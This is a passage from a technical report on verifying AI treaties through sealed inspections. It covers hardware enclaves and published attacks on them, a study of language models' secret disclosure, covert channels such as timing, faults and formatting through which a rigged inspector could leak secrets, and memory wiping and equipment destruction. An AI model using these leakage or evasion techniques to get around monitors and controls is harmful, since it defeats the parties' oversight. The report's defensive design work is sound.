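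The ranges cover three models. The enclave worked as intended in both columns, but it protects against the operator and can't stop a model from answering a cunning question. The defences barely reduced answer quality, but they added time. The model took 2 to 3 seconds to answer, the monitor took 9 more, and the paraphraser took another 29 when it was needed. The attestations added at most 0.13%.

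The real leakage could be higher. An automatic tool decided which items were secret, and Duddu and He note that their figures leave out anything it missed. Qwen3-8B was both the monitor and the judge of whether an answer hinted at a secret, so a hint that got past the monitor could also get past the judge. Duddu and He did not study side-channel attacks on the enclave. Even a 1% chance of revealing a secret per answer would be too much for the host in the running example, which is a good reason to keep the four-word list.

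Duddu and He's system also reads every record in a fixed order, whatever the question, which would help the inspecting party hide which files interest it. This cut an observer's chance of guessing which record mattered from 63% to 5%. The overhead grows with the number of records, and they consider it prohibitive above 100,000 records. The files in the running example total only 100,000 tokens, so the inspector could load them all at the start, and the host would learn nothing from its requests.

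### Models that receive an attestation

In Stephenson and colleagues' model of selling an invention, the seller's program reveals everything because the enclave will delete the information if there is no sale. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested whether real language models behave this way. In an earlier experiment, they had been surprised to find that models playing the board game Diplomacy formed fewer and weaker alliances when an enclave protected their negotiations.

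Ten models then acted as sellers of ten inventions and answered a buyer's question, in 2,000 trials that varied what the seller learned about its surroundings. Another model scored each reply from 0, for revealing nothing, to 1, for revealing everything.

| What the seller's model received | Average score |
|---|---|
| A statement that it was not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| A statement that it was in an enclave | 0.45 |
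| The same statement and a passed attestation | 0.47 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.09 |

All ten models revealed less after a failed attestation. Compared with the unsupported statement alone, a passed attestation led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to reveal much more and GPT-4o far less, while GPT-5.2 hardly changed. On average, it added almost nothing to the effect of the statement, which anybody could have typed.

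None of the models was in an enclave, and the "attestation" was a tool that returned true or false. Bottazzi and Park also assume that a model reveals more because it feels safer, but it may have other reasons. Still, a model can't examine the hardware itself, because it can read only what is in its context window. In a sealed inspection, ordinary software should check the attestation and refuse to send the files if the check fails. If the host left the decision to an AI agent, the agent might open the files because of a false statement.

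### What attestation shows about erasure

Suppose the inspector's published code ends each session by overwriting the files, the questions and the cache. After checking the attestation, the parties know that a genuine chip loaded this code before the files arrived, but not that the code later ran to the end. The machine's operator decides when the virtual machine runs, and could pause it indefinitely just before the overwriting step. The secrets would remain in memory, protected only by the chip's encryption.

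At the end, the parties could ask the inspector for a second statement. It would overwrite its memory and then sign a message with the private key it made at the start. Since the code signs only after overwriting, this signature is better evidence of erasure than the first attestation, but it still depends on the chip having run every instruction and on nobody having stolen the key. The code might also contain a mistake. *AMD SEV-SNP* notes that "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." Or the compiler might have removed the overwriting step, as Sorensen and Khlaaf warned for GPUs.

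An operator could also have recorded the encrypted memory or network traffic during the session. Destroying the key makes those recordings useless, but an attestation does not show that the chip destroyed it. If someone extracts the key first, the recordings may become readable, even if the inspector completely overwrote its own memory.

A stolen signing key is worse still. If the inspecting party owns the server and has extracted the key that signs attestations, it could run a version of the inspector that saves every file and send the host an attestation for the version that erases them, which the host could not tell from a genuine one.

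### Published attacks on enclaves

Researchers have published several attacks since late 2024 that break one or more of these protections:

| Attack | Access needed | Reported cost | What the user loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM (December 2024) | Memory modules and control of the server's software | About $10 | Trust in AMD SEV-SNP attestations |
| Battering RAM (2025) | A device fitted between a DDR4 memory module and its slot | About $50 | Secrecy of enclave memory |
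| TEE.fail (October 2025) | A similar device for the newer DDR5 memory, plus control of the server's software | Under $1,000 | Secrecy of enclave memory, and trust in Intel and Nvidia attestations |
| MilanLaunchy with BadFuse (May 2026) | Software only | No special equipment | Trust in attestations from first-generation SEV-SNP chips |
| GPUHammer, GDDRHammer, GeForge, GPUBreach (2025–2026) | Running a program on the GPU | No special equipment | Correct results, and control of the computer |

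AMD responded to BadRAM with firmware that checks the memory modules when the machine starts. Battering RAM gets around this check because its device can behave normally during start-up and interfere later.

Battering RAM and TEE.fail exploit the same weakness, according to *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026). Current server chips encrypt memory so that the same data at the same address always encrypts to the same ciphertext, which lets an observer recognise repeats. Intel's older consumer SGX chips changed the encryption with every write, but Intel discontinued them, partly for performance reasons. A fix would require new hardware, and Sakurai considers it unrealistic to wait for one.

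TEE.fail is the most serious of these attacks for a sealed inspection, because it works on current enclaves. CyberInsider reports that the researchers needed physical access and administrator rights, and Daily Security Review's *TEE.Fail Attack Undermines Confidential Computing on Intel, AMD, and NVIDIA CPUs* puts the cost of the device at under $1,000. On Intel's machines, they could extract the key that signs attestations. SecurityWeek explains that the attack also breaks GPU attestation, because Nvidia's GPU enclaves rely on a protected virtual machine on an Intel or AMD processor. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted a private signing key from widely used encryption software on an AMD machine, even with a newer defence called Ciphertext Hiding switched on. The inspector signs its verdicts with a similar key, so a host that stole it could forge any verdict. The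 Hacker News found no evidence that anyone had used the attack outside the laboratory.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack affects several recent generations of its Xeon processors, and repeats that Intel's enclaves are not meant to resist physical attacks of this type. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Excluding physical attacks is reasonable for a cloud company's customers, who mainly worry about hackers and dishonest administrators, but in a sealed inspection the party holding the machine may also have the most to gain from breaking into it.

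*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes an attack that needs only software. AMD had given each firmware version its own signing key so that an attestation could prove that a machine has the latest security fixes. The attack extracts the secret from which the chip derives all of these keys. The paper demonstrates it on EPYC Milan, AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, so parties should at least rule out that generation.

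The GPU attacks flip bits in the graphics card's memory. Tom's Hardware's *New 'GeForge' and 'GDDRHammer' attacks can fully infiltrate your system* reports that one flipped bit reduced a model's accuracy from 80% to 0.1%. An inspector damaged this way might still return one of its four permitted words. GeForge gave the attacker full control of a computer with an Nvidia RTX 3060 card, according to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips* (2026). ThaiCERT's *GPUBreach Technique Exploits GPU Bit-Flips to Achieve Root-Level System Compromise* (2026) reports that GPUBreach also gives the attacker full control, even when the computer restricts which memory the card can reach. These attacks target GDDR6 memory, while the H100 and B200 use HBM. The attacker also has to run a program on the same GPU, so an inspector that has the GPU to itself is much less exposed.

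Sakurai proposes countering the physical attacks by proving who looks after the machine. Every enclave-capable processor has a unique number, which its attestations or certificates reveal. A trustworthy organisation would sign a certificate for each chip in its care, and a user would check that the number in the attestation matches a certificate. The check takes about 5 milliseconds. An attacker who broke into a machine at home could then no longer pass it off as one in a guarded data centre. Intel and AMD offer similar schemes, but each works only with its maker's chips, and AMD's is meant for cloud companies.

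Such a certificate is useful if a neutral party runs the site. If the host or the inspecting party runs it, the certificate only confirms that a possible attacker holds the machine, a case that Sakurai explicitly excludes. Custody also affects p, the chance in Stephenson and colleagues' formula that a breach is detected, because somebody who attacks their own machine in their own building is unlikely to be noticed. If p is 1%, one provider can safely hold a secret worth at most about 1% of the penalty for a breach, and a group of three can hold one worth about 9%.

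### Enclaves between rival states

Researchers who study AI treaties disagree about how much to rely on enclaves. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) suggested that two countries could use them to test each other's models. The enclave would run only code both had approved, and neither side would see the other's sensitive data. They expected basic versions to be available soon, but doubted that existing chips could withstand a well-resourced state.

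Baker and colleagues list enclaves as helpful but not required, because their plan has six layers of verification and a failure in one need not ruin the others. To address distrust of the chip's maker, they suggest that revoking the old cryptographic keys might transfer the power to approve what runs on a chip from the maker to a verifier the parties choose. This could stop Nvidia, for example, from approving a program on its own. It would not remove a backdoor from the chip, though, and the parties would still rely on the maker's design and factory.

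Cankaya of MIRI goes furthest, with separate clusters that let rival states avoid relying on any shared chip. He assumes a state will have plenty of time to attack hardware it holds. If so, a $1,000 device that defeats an enclave is reason enough not to depend on enclaves.

The three positions differ mainly in how much is lost when an enclave fails. In Scher and Thiergart's mutual tests, a broken enclave exposes the data directly, while in Baker and colleagues' plan it removes one safeguard among several. For companies that can sue each other, an enclave at a reputable cloud provider may be enough. Rival states could still put one inside the jointly guarded room. The guards would make it hard to attach a device to the memory modules, and before loading any files, the parties could check that the chip number in the attestation matches the processor in front of them. Neither measure would protect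 them from the chip's maker. Baker and colleagues list both Nvidia and Huawei among the companies that have built or announced enclaves for AI chips. The United States is unlikely to trust Huawei's, and China has similar reasons to distrust Nvidia's.

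## Limiting what the verdict can carry out

A sealed room or an enclave should keep in everything except the verdict. The inspecting party keeps the verdict, so erasing the inspector afterwards can't take back what the verdict revealed. Before the session starts, the two sides therefore have to limit what the verdict can reveal.

### Counting the bits

If the inspector answers K questions and picks each answer from a list of A words, the answers together reveal at most

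K × log₂ A bits.

Rowstron's example settings of 40 questions and four possible answer words give a limit of 40 × 2 = 80 bits. Forty answers can form 4⁴⁰ = 2⁸⁰ different sequences, or about 1.2 × 10²⁴. The inspecting party leaves with one of those sequences, so it can sort the possible contents of the host's files into at most that many groups. The limit still holds if the inspecting party chooses each question after seeing the previous answer.

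An honest session reveals much less. If nine answers in ten are "true" and the rest "false", each answer carries about 0.47 bits on average, and 40 answers carry about 19 bits. But the inspecting party may ask questions that have nothing to do with the treaty. In Rowstron's example, it asks whether the first bit of a secret key is 1, then asks the same about each remaining bit. It can also extract two bits with one question by telling the inspector to answer "true" if the next two bits are 00, "false" for 01, "unsure" for 10 and "error" for 11.

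A leak of b bits multiplies the chance of guessing a secret by at most 2ᵇ. After a full session, a 256-bit key still has 2¹⁷⁶ possible values, far too many to try. A six-digit code has only a million possible values. Ten questions are enough to extract one, so a full session could leak four.

Restricting the verdict to a fixed list of words matters as well as limiting the number of bits. *Answer-Only Disclosure* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies assistants that answer questions about private documents in free text, and limits their leakage in nats, a unit of about 1.44 bits. A limit of 4 nats, or nearly 6 bits, still allows a 34% chance of guessing a six-digit code, because it applies to the average leakage. An assistant could stay within it by revealing the whole code one time in three and nothing otherwise. With a fixed list of four words, a single answer can raise the chance of guessing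 the code from one in a million to at most four in a million.

### Budgets across sessions

Rowstron writes that the 80-bit limit makes it infeasible to extract a 256-bit key. This is true for one session, but the answers from several sessions can together reveal more than 80 bits.

| Sessions | Most the answers can reveal | Values of a 256-bit key left to try |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 bits | 2¹⁷⁶ |
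| 2 | 160 bits | 2⁹⁶ |
| 3 | 240 bits | 65,536 |
| 4 | 320 bits | 1 |

Four sessions reveal the whole key. Three are enough in practice if the inspecting party has something encrypted with the key, because a laptop can try the remaining 65,536 values almost instantly. For a 128-bit key, even one session may be enough, because it leaves 2⁴⁸ values, which a machine trying a billion keys per second would get through in just over three days.

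Larger secrets are much safer. The host's 400 KB of files contain 3.2 million bits, so copying them out through the answers would take 40,000 sessions, or about 21,000 if the inspector first compressed them to 210 KB.

Rowstron lets the host limit the number of questions per period. This slows the leak without stopping it, since a party with one session a month could extract the key in four months, and four cooperating parties with one session each could do it in one. Yuan and colleagues point out that budgets add up across answers about the same private material, so they recommend keeping one account per document. In an inspection, the account should be tied to the secret rather than to the repository's hash, because editing one line of the repository changes the hash but not any key stored there. When the host replaces the key, that part of the account can reset to zero.

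The inspector can't keep this running total, because it forgets everything after each session. The host can, since in Rowstron's prototype it signs a ticket stating the question limit before every session. The inspecting party should keep copies of the tickets, or the host could avoid an inspection by falsely claiming that the budget had run out. The running total contains nothing secret, so all the parties to a treaty could see it.

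Rowstron also suggests letting the host approve each question before the inspector answers it. The host would surely refuse a question about the bits of a key. But it would also see every legitimate question in advance, which the inspecting party may not want.

### What else can travel with an answer

The 80-bit limit assumes that each answer is one word from the list and nothing else. The table shows how much information several additions to an answer could carry if someone had rigged the inspector to leak secrets through them.

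| Addition | Most it can carry per answer | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| An explanation of 100 tokens | 1,700 bits | Release only words on the list |
| A confidence score from 0 to 100 | 6.7 bits | Leave it out |
| Capital letters in "unsure" | 6 bits | Convert everything to lower case |
| The last six digits of a timestamp in microseconds | 20 bits | Each side uses its own clock |
| A delay of up to 1,023 seconds | 10 bits | Release every answer at a fixed time |
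| A deliberate fault | about 1 bit | Limit the number of faults |
| The choice of one file out of 100 to flag | 6.6 bits | Allow one flag per session |

Explanations and scores are the most tempting additions to a verdict because they help an honest inspecting party, but they also help an attacker. Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, found that attackers who saw only a model's answers needed about a thousand queries to succeed, against about a hundred if they also saw the probability of each token and a few dozen if they saw the model's reasoning. An inspecting party that wants to know how sure the inspector is can instead ask the same question in three different ways, all of which the budget already counts.

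Rowstron enforces the list with a hard-coded filter, which checks that each reply is one of the four words in lower case. Ordinary code is better here than a second language model, because both sides can read a few lines of code and a cleverly worded question can't change what the code does. If someone tricks the inspector into outputting a whole file, the filter should replace the text with "error".

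Secrets can leak through messages other than the final answer, so checking only the answer can miss them. In one test, Yuan and colleagues hid random six-digit codes in documents. A small model that could read the documents drafted answers, and a larger remote model that couldn't read them corrected the drafts. In the 48 sessions where the question asked for the code, it never appeared in the final answer, but in five of them the remote model received the full code in drafts that it then rejected.

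Their remedy is a system in which every outgoing message depends only on public information and the final answer. They tested it by reconstructing the messages from that information and the remote model's replies, and all 57,372 reconstructions matched. After a session, a host could do the same by using the questions and verdicts to work out exactly which bytes should have left, then comparing them with its copy of the traffic. Rowstron's prototype would fail this test because the inspecting party takes home an encrypted log. Even if nobody opens the log, its length shows roughly how much the inspector read and wrote. To prevent this, the host could keep the log, or the inspector could pad every log to the same length.

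### Fixed times

The inspector's working time reveals information even when nobody has rigged it. When Rowstron asked six simple questions about his own code, the answers took between 16 and 126 seconds. The fastest needed two requests to the files and the slowest thirteen, so an inspecting party that timed the answers could estimate how far the inspector had to search. Zhang, Saileshwar and Lie (2024), in *Time Will Tell*, used the same effect on the language models of the time. A model writes one token after another, so its response time shows how long its output is. From the length alone, they could tell with more than 70% precision which category a model had assigned to a text.

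Rowstron expects the varying delay of an internet connection to hide some of the differences in reply time when the inspector uses a remote model, but ordinary network delays are far too short to hide a difference of 110 seconds. He also suggests making every reply take the same time, for example 20 minutes, though he did not build this. At 20 minutes each, forty replies would take more than 13 hours. None of his 21 audits averaged more than 133 seconds per question, so the parties could probably use 12-minute slots and finish in eight hours. If the inspector hasn't finished by the end of a slot, it answers "unsure", which is already counted in the 80 bits.

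Alternatively, the inspecting party could submit all its questions at the start and receive all the answers together at an agreed time. Only the total time then has to be fixed, and the inspector can spend longer on hard questions. But the inspecting party can no longer base a question on an earlier answer. The agent that asks the questions in Rowstron's prototype does this.

Cankaya proposes that the host's converter, which retransmits each answer with a new laser, release answers in batches or at random times. Random delays only blur a signal hidden in the timing, so an attacker who can repeat the signal often enough may still read it. Releasing answers at fixed times removes it. His network sensors also send no timestamps, because the last digits could contain a hidden message. Instead, each side records when messages arrive.

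### Faults and retries

When the clusters disagree, no answer leaves, but the inspecting party learns that they disagreed. Cryptographers know this problem from *dual execution*, a way for two parties to compute something jointly without showing each other their inputs. They run the computation twice, each party preparing the scrambled program for one run, and reveal the result only if the runs agree. *Decentralized Certificate Authorities* (2017) describes how one party can cheat by preparing a program that works correctly for only some inputs, so that the comparison shows which kind of input the other party has. *McFIL* (2023), a study of what the results of such computations give away, notes that a cheating party can gain one bit this way on each execution.

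The inspecting party could rig its cluster to disagree whenever the host's files mention a particular chip. The resulting fault would reveal this even though the inspecting party never openly asked about it. If the parties allow any number of faults and repeat each failed question, 40 questions can carry 40 extra bits, for a total of 120. If they allow at most two faults per session, on different questions, there are 821 possible patterns of faults, which carry less than 10 extra bits. Allowing only one fault lowers this to a little over 5.

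The rule for restarting matters just as much. If the parties restart with a fresh budget after a fault, a machine that fails after the 39th answer gives the inspecting party up to 78 uncounted bits. The count should therefore include every answer that left before the fault. Cankaya lists as an open question how much leakage to accept from failures and retries.

### What a bad verdict has to contain

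The safest verdict is a single "compliant" or "not compliant" for the whole session, which reveals one bit but gives the inspecting party very little to act on. Suppose one host in 50 cheats, and the inspector catches 90% of cheats but wrongly accuses 2% of honest hosts. Of 10,000 hosts, it would rightly accuse 180 and wrongly accuse 196, so more than half of its accusations would be false. An accused host would also have trouble defending itself, because it would not know which file or rule was the problem.

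A tight limit on leakage harms some kinds of answer more than others. Yuan and colleagues gave a small model school maths problems and let a larger remote model help without seeing the numbers in them. The small model solved 41% of the problems alone. With help and no limit on leakage it solved 83%, and each answer was counted as leaking about 104 bits on average. With a limit of 23 bits it solved about 2%, because the system fell back on the remote model, which didn't know the numbers. When the questions were about documents and the answers were short, two thirds of the answers stayed within the same limit, and the limit made little difference to their quality. An inspection should therefore avoid questions whose answers have to repeat the host's data.

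The inspecting party can put the detail into its questions instead, since a long, specific question leaks no more than a short one. When Rowstron had his system check whether his own code matched his paper, the agent asking the questions needed eight, and the answers could reveal at most 16 bits in total. From those answers it wrote a paragraph listing the components it had confirmed and one data structure it could not find in the form the paper described.

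A "not compliant" verdict still has to identify what is wrong. In Cankaya's design, the inspecting party already holds hashes of the host's data, so the verdict can point to the hash of the suspicious item. The host then knows which file it has to explain and can't substitute another.

In the running example, the host would have to give the inspecting party the list of file hashes before the session. If the list has 100 entries, flagging one of them adds 6.6 bits, but letting the inspector flag any selection of files could add 100 bits, more than all 40 answers carry. The filter should also check that the flagged hash is on the list. Otherwise a rigged inspector could put 256 bits of a secret where the hash belongs. Sending the item's number on the list instead of its hash avoids this.

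The verdict could also give the number of the broken rule. With eight rules and 100 files, there are 800 ways to say "not compliant". Adding "compliant", "unsure" and "error" makes 803 possible messages, or just under 10 bits. If the inspector sends one such message after the 40 answers, the session can reveal almost 90 bits.

The parties could save most of that by keeping the 40 answers inside and releasing only the final message. It would then take 27 sessions to reveal a 256-bit key completely. But the program that chooses the questions would also have to run inside, where the inspecting party couldn't steer it. The inspecting party would also see only one problem per session, even if there were several. To find out more, it could ask narrower questions about the flagged file in another session, but that session would draw on the same budget, as would any appeal that runs the inspector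 again.

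## Wiping, resetting and destroying the equipment

After the last answer leaves the room, the machines still hold the host's 400 KB of files, the 40 questions and the 33 GB attention cache. The table lists five ways to get rid of this data, from the cheapest to the surest, and the parties can combine these methods.

| Method | What it removes | Who can see that it happened | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
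| End the inspector's program | Access to the data, but not the data | Whoever controls the operating system | The data stays until something overwrites it |
| Cut the power and wait | The contents of main and GPU memory | Anyone in the room | Cold memory, a hidden battery, chips that need no power |
| Overwrite | Whatever the wiping program can reach | Nobody directly, unless the parties run a timed test of the full memory | The program can't overwrite itself or spare flash |
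| Destroy the key | Everything encrypted with it | Nobody | Somebody copied the key |
| Destroy the hardware | Everything in the parts destroyed | Both parties | Somebody swapped a part, or the fragments are too big |

Ending the program is the least effective method, because the operating system marks the memory as free but the data remains until another program writes over it. *ram-wipe against RAM attacks*, by the firmware developer 3mdeb, explains how a *warm boot* attack exploits this. The attacker restarts the machine without cutting the power, loads a different operating system and searches the memory for data left from before the restart.

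### Cutting the power

Main memory and GPU memory are both made of DRAM, which stores each bit as electric charge in a tiny capacitor. The charge leaks away, so the machine renews it, typically every 32 or 64 milliseconds. Most cells can hold their data much longer than that (*Improving DRAM Performance, Reliability, and Security by Rigorously Understanding Intrinsic DRAM Operation*, 2023).

Halderman, Schoen and colleagues, in *Lest We Remember*, made the danger widely known in 2008. They cut the power to ordinary computers, restarted them with a tiny program that copied the memory, and extracted the keys to encrypted disks. Engineers have since repeated the measurements on newer memory:

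| Published | Memory tested | At working or room temperature | Cooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Six computers sold from 1999 to 2007 | Complete loss after 2.5 to 35 seconds | At −50 °C, typically under 1% of bits lost after 10 minutes |
| 2017 | Five DDR3 and two DDR4 modules | Much of the data lost within 3 seconds | At −25 °C, 90–99% kept during a 5-second move to another machine |
| 2025 | Six DDR4 and six DDR5 modules | Eleven lost nearly everything within 7 seconds, one took 2 minutes | Not tested |

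The 2017 figures come from *Cold Boot Attacks are Still Hot*, by Yitbarek, Aga and colleagues, and the latest from 3mdeb's *Research of RAM data remanence times, part 2* (2025). 3mdeb filled each module with a pseudorandom pattern, cut the power and counted the bits that had changed. A result of 50% means nothing useful is left, because random bits match the original half the time. In the slow module, a 4 GB Kingston part, 6% of the bits had changed after 20 seconds, 47.5% after 80 seconds and 49.5% after two minutes. An 8 GB module from the same product family lost everything within a second. 3mdeb ran each series only once, at 18–19 °C.

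Losing part of the data in memory is not enough. 3mdeb shows that a sentence with 10% of its bits changed is already hard for a person to read. But Halderman and colleagues could rebuild in a few seconds nearly any 128-bit AES key with 10% of its bits decayed, because programs keep values computed from the key next to it in memory.

3mdeb's *Conclusions from RAM data remanence tests* (2025) recommends staying with a computer for two minutes after shutting it down. That is sensible for someone worried about a thief, but a host facing a state's laboratory can wait longer. About half the cells in the 33 GB cache, roughly 130 billion, hold a charge. In the Kingston module, about 5% of charged cells were still charged after 80 seconds and about 1% after 120 seconds, a fivefold drop in 40 seconds. If the drop continued at that rate, fewer than one of the 130 billion cells would still be charged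 after about 11 minutes.

This estimate rests on two readings from one module, and Halderman and colleagues found that decay slows towards the end. None of these tests covered the stacked memory (HBM) in AI accelerators, which may lose its data faster or slower. The parties should therefore wait an hour, which adds little to an eight-hour session.

They also need to keep the memory warm. *Enabling Effective Error Mitigation in Memory Chips That Use On-Die Error-Correcting Codes* (2022) tested 368 low-power DRAM chips and found that the share of cells that lost their data within a few seconds rose about tenfold for every 10 °C of warming. If the memory is cold enough, even an hour's wait erases almost nothing. Halderman and colleagues kept a module in liquid nitrogen for 60 minutes, and it lost only 0.17% of its bits. The parties should tape thermometers to the memory before the session, and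 people from both sides should stay with the machines until the hour is over.

Pulling the plug doesn't always cut the power immediately, either. In some of 3mdeb's tests, capacitors in the power supply kept the computer running after it was unplugged, so the engineers started the timer only when the power light went out. An attacker can also keep memory modules running from an external supply. *SRAM Has No Chill* describes a related attack on the memory inside a processor, which works because different parts of a modern chip have separate power supplies. Yitbarek and colleagues warn of modules that fit an ordinary DDR4 slot but keep their contents without power. Both sides should therefore open the servers before the session and look for batteries and unfamiliar modules.

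### Overwriting memory

Overwriting works best before the power goes off, while the door is still shut. Its main weakness is the memory that the wiping program and its operating system occupy. The tool that 3mdeb tested, ram-wipe, fills memory with zeros as a Linux computer shuts down, then starts a fresh copy of Linux and wipes again.

3mdeb first ran the opening stage alone on an emulated computer with 4 GB of memory. In the upper 2 GB, it left about 540 MB untouched, most of it in use by running programs. A search of the remaining data found no disk encryption keys, so the tool had done what its makers wanted. But the host's files would fit in far less than 540 MB. The wipe also doesn't run if the power fails suddenly.

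Servers usually have error-correcting (ECC) memory, and their firmware fills all of it with a fixed pattern at start-up, because reading uninitialised memory would cause errors. Restarting such a server therefore wipes its memory. This wipe also prevented 3mdeb from measuring decay in ECC memory. However, the firmware belongs to whoever supplied the machine, and a thief can move the modules to another computer that doesn't wipe them. Halderman and colleagues note that error correction might help the thief repair decayed bits.

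A rigged machine can report that it has finished wiping its memory when it has wiped nothing. Until the parties can test the memory itself, overwriting can supplement the hour without power but can't replace it.

### Why the room should have no disks

Solid-state drives use flash memory, which keeps its contents without power for years. A drive can't overwrite flash data in place, because it writes a small *page* at a time but can erase only a much larger *block*. When a program saves a new version of a file, the drive writes it elsewhere and marks the old pages as invalid. The drive's controller keeps a map from the addresses the computer uses to the data's physical locations.

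The controller leaves old copies of data behind when it moves data to keep wear even across blocks, gathers the valid pages from half-empty blocks into a new one, or retires blocks that have started to fail. Drives have spare capacity for this work. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a draft guideline for the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a drive with 1,024 GB of flash, of which the user can address only 900 GB. Overwriting every address the computer can access might leave old data in the other 124 GB, which has room for 310,000 copies of the host's files.

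A computer can use the TRIM command to tell a drive which data it no longer needs. But each erasure wears the flash out a little, so Ahn and Lee (2022), in *Security of IoT Device*, expect manufacturers who guarantee, say, 1,000 erasures per block to make their drives carry out the command infrequently. They also point out that someone who controls the drive's controller can reach the old blocks without taking the drive apart.

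Reading the drive back can't show that it is clean. The controller uses its map to handle every read, so data in a block missing from the map never appears. A rigged controller could also return zeros for data it never erased. Ahn and Lee propose a stricter test that compares each block with the original data bit by bit and passes it only if more bits differ than the drive's error correction could repair. But this test needs direct access to the flash and a copy of the secret, so only the host could run it, not the inspecting party.

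The best solution is to use servers without disks. They can receive the inspector's software and the 140 GB model over the fibre link and keep them in memory, or the parties can load both from a drive and take the drive out of the room before the host's files arrive. If the session needs a disk, the parties should plan to destroy it.

A server without disks still contains some flash, such as the chips that hold the firmware for the main board, the management controller, the network cards and the GPUs. Manufacturers can supply a *statement of volatility*, which lists the parts of a machine that keep data without power, though Chandramouli and Hibbard advise caution when comparing statements from different makers. The 400 KB of files would fit in many of these chips. Normal operation would not require writing them there, so this matters mainly if somebody has rigged the machine.

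### Destroying the key

With *cryptographic erasure*, the parties encrypt the data from the start and later destroy only the key. This can take a fraction of a second regardless of disk size, and it covers data in spare flash blocks that overwriting misses. Chandramouli and Hibbard require that encryption be on before any sensitive data arrives and that every copy of the key be destroyed, including backups. Keys that protect other keys must meet the same standard.

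Nobody can see whether those conditions hold. The encrypted data looks the same before and after the key is erased, and a 256-bit key is only 32 bytes long, so it is much easier to hide than the host's files. Anyone who kept the encrypted data can also wait for a weakness in the cipher, which could matter for secrets that stay valuable for decades.

An enclave's processor encrypts memory with a key that it makes at start-up. The key should vanish when the power goes off, so a thief who removes the memory modules while they still hold data can't read them. This encryption is far stronger than the *scrambling* in ordinary processors, which mixes data with a pseudorandom pattern before writing it to memory. Yitbarek and colleagues broke the scrambling on Intel's 2015 Skylake processors by using blocks of memory that contained only zeros, which revealed the pattern. They recommended real encryption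 instead, with a new key made at each start.

Nvidia's H100 and H200 don't protect GPU memory in this way, as Shumailov and colleagues noted, so on those chips the attention cache remains until the memory loses its charge. The inspector's private key must be erased too, or someone who recorded the host's encrypted files could use it to read them.

If the parties must use a disk, they can make its encryption key from two random numbers, one from each side, as the American TRIS warhead system did for its signing key. Once the power is off, either side can make the disk unreadable by destroying its own number, even if the other side keeps theirs. A rigged machine could still save the combined key in a firmware chip.

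### What the official guideline asks for

The guideline in force is Revision 2 of NIST's SP 800-88, which Chandramouli and Hibbard completed on 26 September 2025. It replaced the edition of 2014. Their draft of July 2025 defines three categories:

- *Clear* overwrites or resets all the storage a user can address. It protects against someone who reads the device through its normal interface.
- *Purge* makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the device usable. Cryptographic erasure belongs here, as do special erase commands built into drives.
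- *Destroy* gives the same protection against laboratories and leaves the device unable to store data.

Clearing is too weak for a sealed inspection because a rival state could try to recover the data in a laboratory. Purging with a built-in command requires trusting the manufacturer. The draft advises against overwriting a disk many times, up to 39 passes in some schemes, and recommends purging or destruction instead. According to NIST (2025), the final version leaves most technical details to the industry standard IEEE 2883, National Security Agency specifications, or another standard that the organisation has approved.

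The draft guideline separates *verification* from *validation*. Verification means checking that the erasure finished properly, by looking at the tool's status and error messages or at the remains of a destroyed device. Validation means deciding whether the data is out of reach. A shredder may finish without a fault and still leave pieces 50% larger than allowed, in which case verification succeeds and validation fails. The draft does not require anyone to read back samples from the device after clearing or purging unless the organisation asks for it.

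These rules suit an organisation that erases its own equipment and has no reason to fake the result. In a sealed inspection, whoever reads the status message may want the data to survive. NIST's guidelines also don't apply to American national security systems without special approval, so two governments would have to write their own procedure. They could still use NIST's certificate, which records each device's maker, model and serial number, the method and tool, and the names and signatures of those who checked.

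### Destroying equipment with both parties watching

A joint procedure could run as follows:

1. Before the session, both sides list every part that can store data, with its serial number, and photograph it. They put their own seals on each server.
2. After the session, they cut the power and wait the hour with people from both sides in the room.
3. They check the seals, compare every part with the list and count the parts.
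4. They move the parts to a furnace or grinder on the same site. Both sides keep the parts in view the whole way.
5. They examine the remains together, and repeat the process if any piece is larger than agreed.
6. Both sides sign the certificate, and each keeps a copy.

The easiest way to cheat is to destroy a duplicate and keep the original. Serial numbers alone won't prevent this, since a state can print a label or reprogram a chip. The parties need marks that are hard to copy, such as the random crystal pattern in a weld that Sandia's engineers used to identify TRIS units. They also have to start listing the equipment when it enters the room. Chandramouli and Hibbard warn that if an organisation records devices only when it erases them, its records won't show whether a device went missing earlier.

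The agreed particle size should depend on how densely the parts can store data. Modern flash holds roughly 2 GB per square millimetre, so a fragment 2 mm square could hold about 8 GB, or 20,000 copies of the host's files. Reading such a fragment would be very difficult, but Chandramouli and Hibbard recommend shredding and pulverising only for the least sensitive data. They also warn that a laboratory may be able to read parts of a device that has been bent, cut or shot through. The parties should therefore melt or burn the flash chips.

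Ordinary DRAM holds no data once it has lost its charge, so destroying the GPUs helps only if someone may have hidden permanent storage in them.

### What destruction costs

Servers with eight H100 GPUs have sold for roughly $300,000 each. If each of the three parties in Cankaya's design brings one, destroying all three after a session costs about $900,000, or $22,500 for each of the 40 answers. At one session a week, that is about $47 million a year.

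Reusing the servers is far cheaper than destroying them. If each server lasts five years, an hour's wait uses up about $7 of its value, or about $20 per session for all three. Staff time would cost more.

The parties could also destroy only the parts that keep data. Firmware chips usually cost a few dollars each, and a technician could unsolder them and fit new ones in front of both sides. This is slow, though, and may damage a board. They could instead leave the same servers in the locked room for years and destroy them at the end. Over 100 sessions, the $900,000 comes to $9,000 per session.

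### Who keeps the machines

If the inspecting party wants to take its server home, the host shouldn't rely on a power cut to erase it. The host didn't build the machine and can't be sure it has found every chip that could hold 400 KB. It should insist that the server stay on site until the parties destroy it. The inspecting party then loses a server worth $300,000, and the parties should agree in advance who pays for it.

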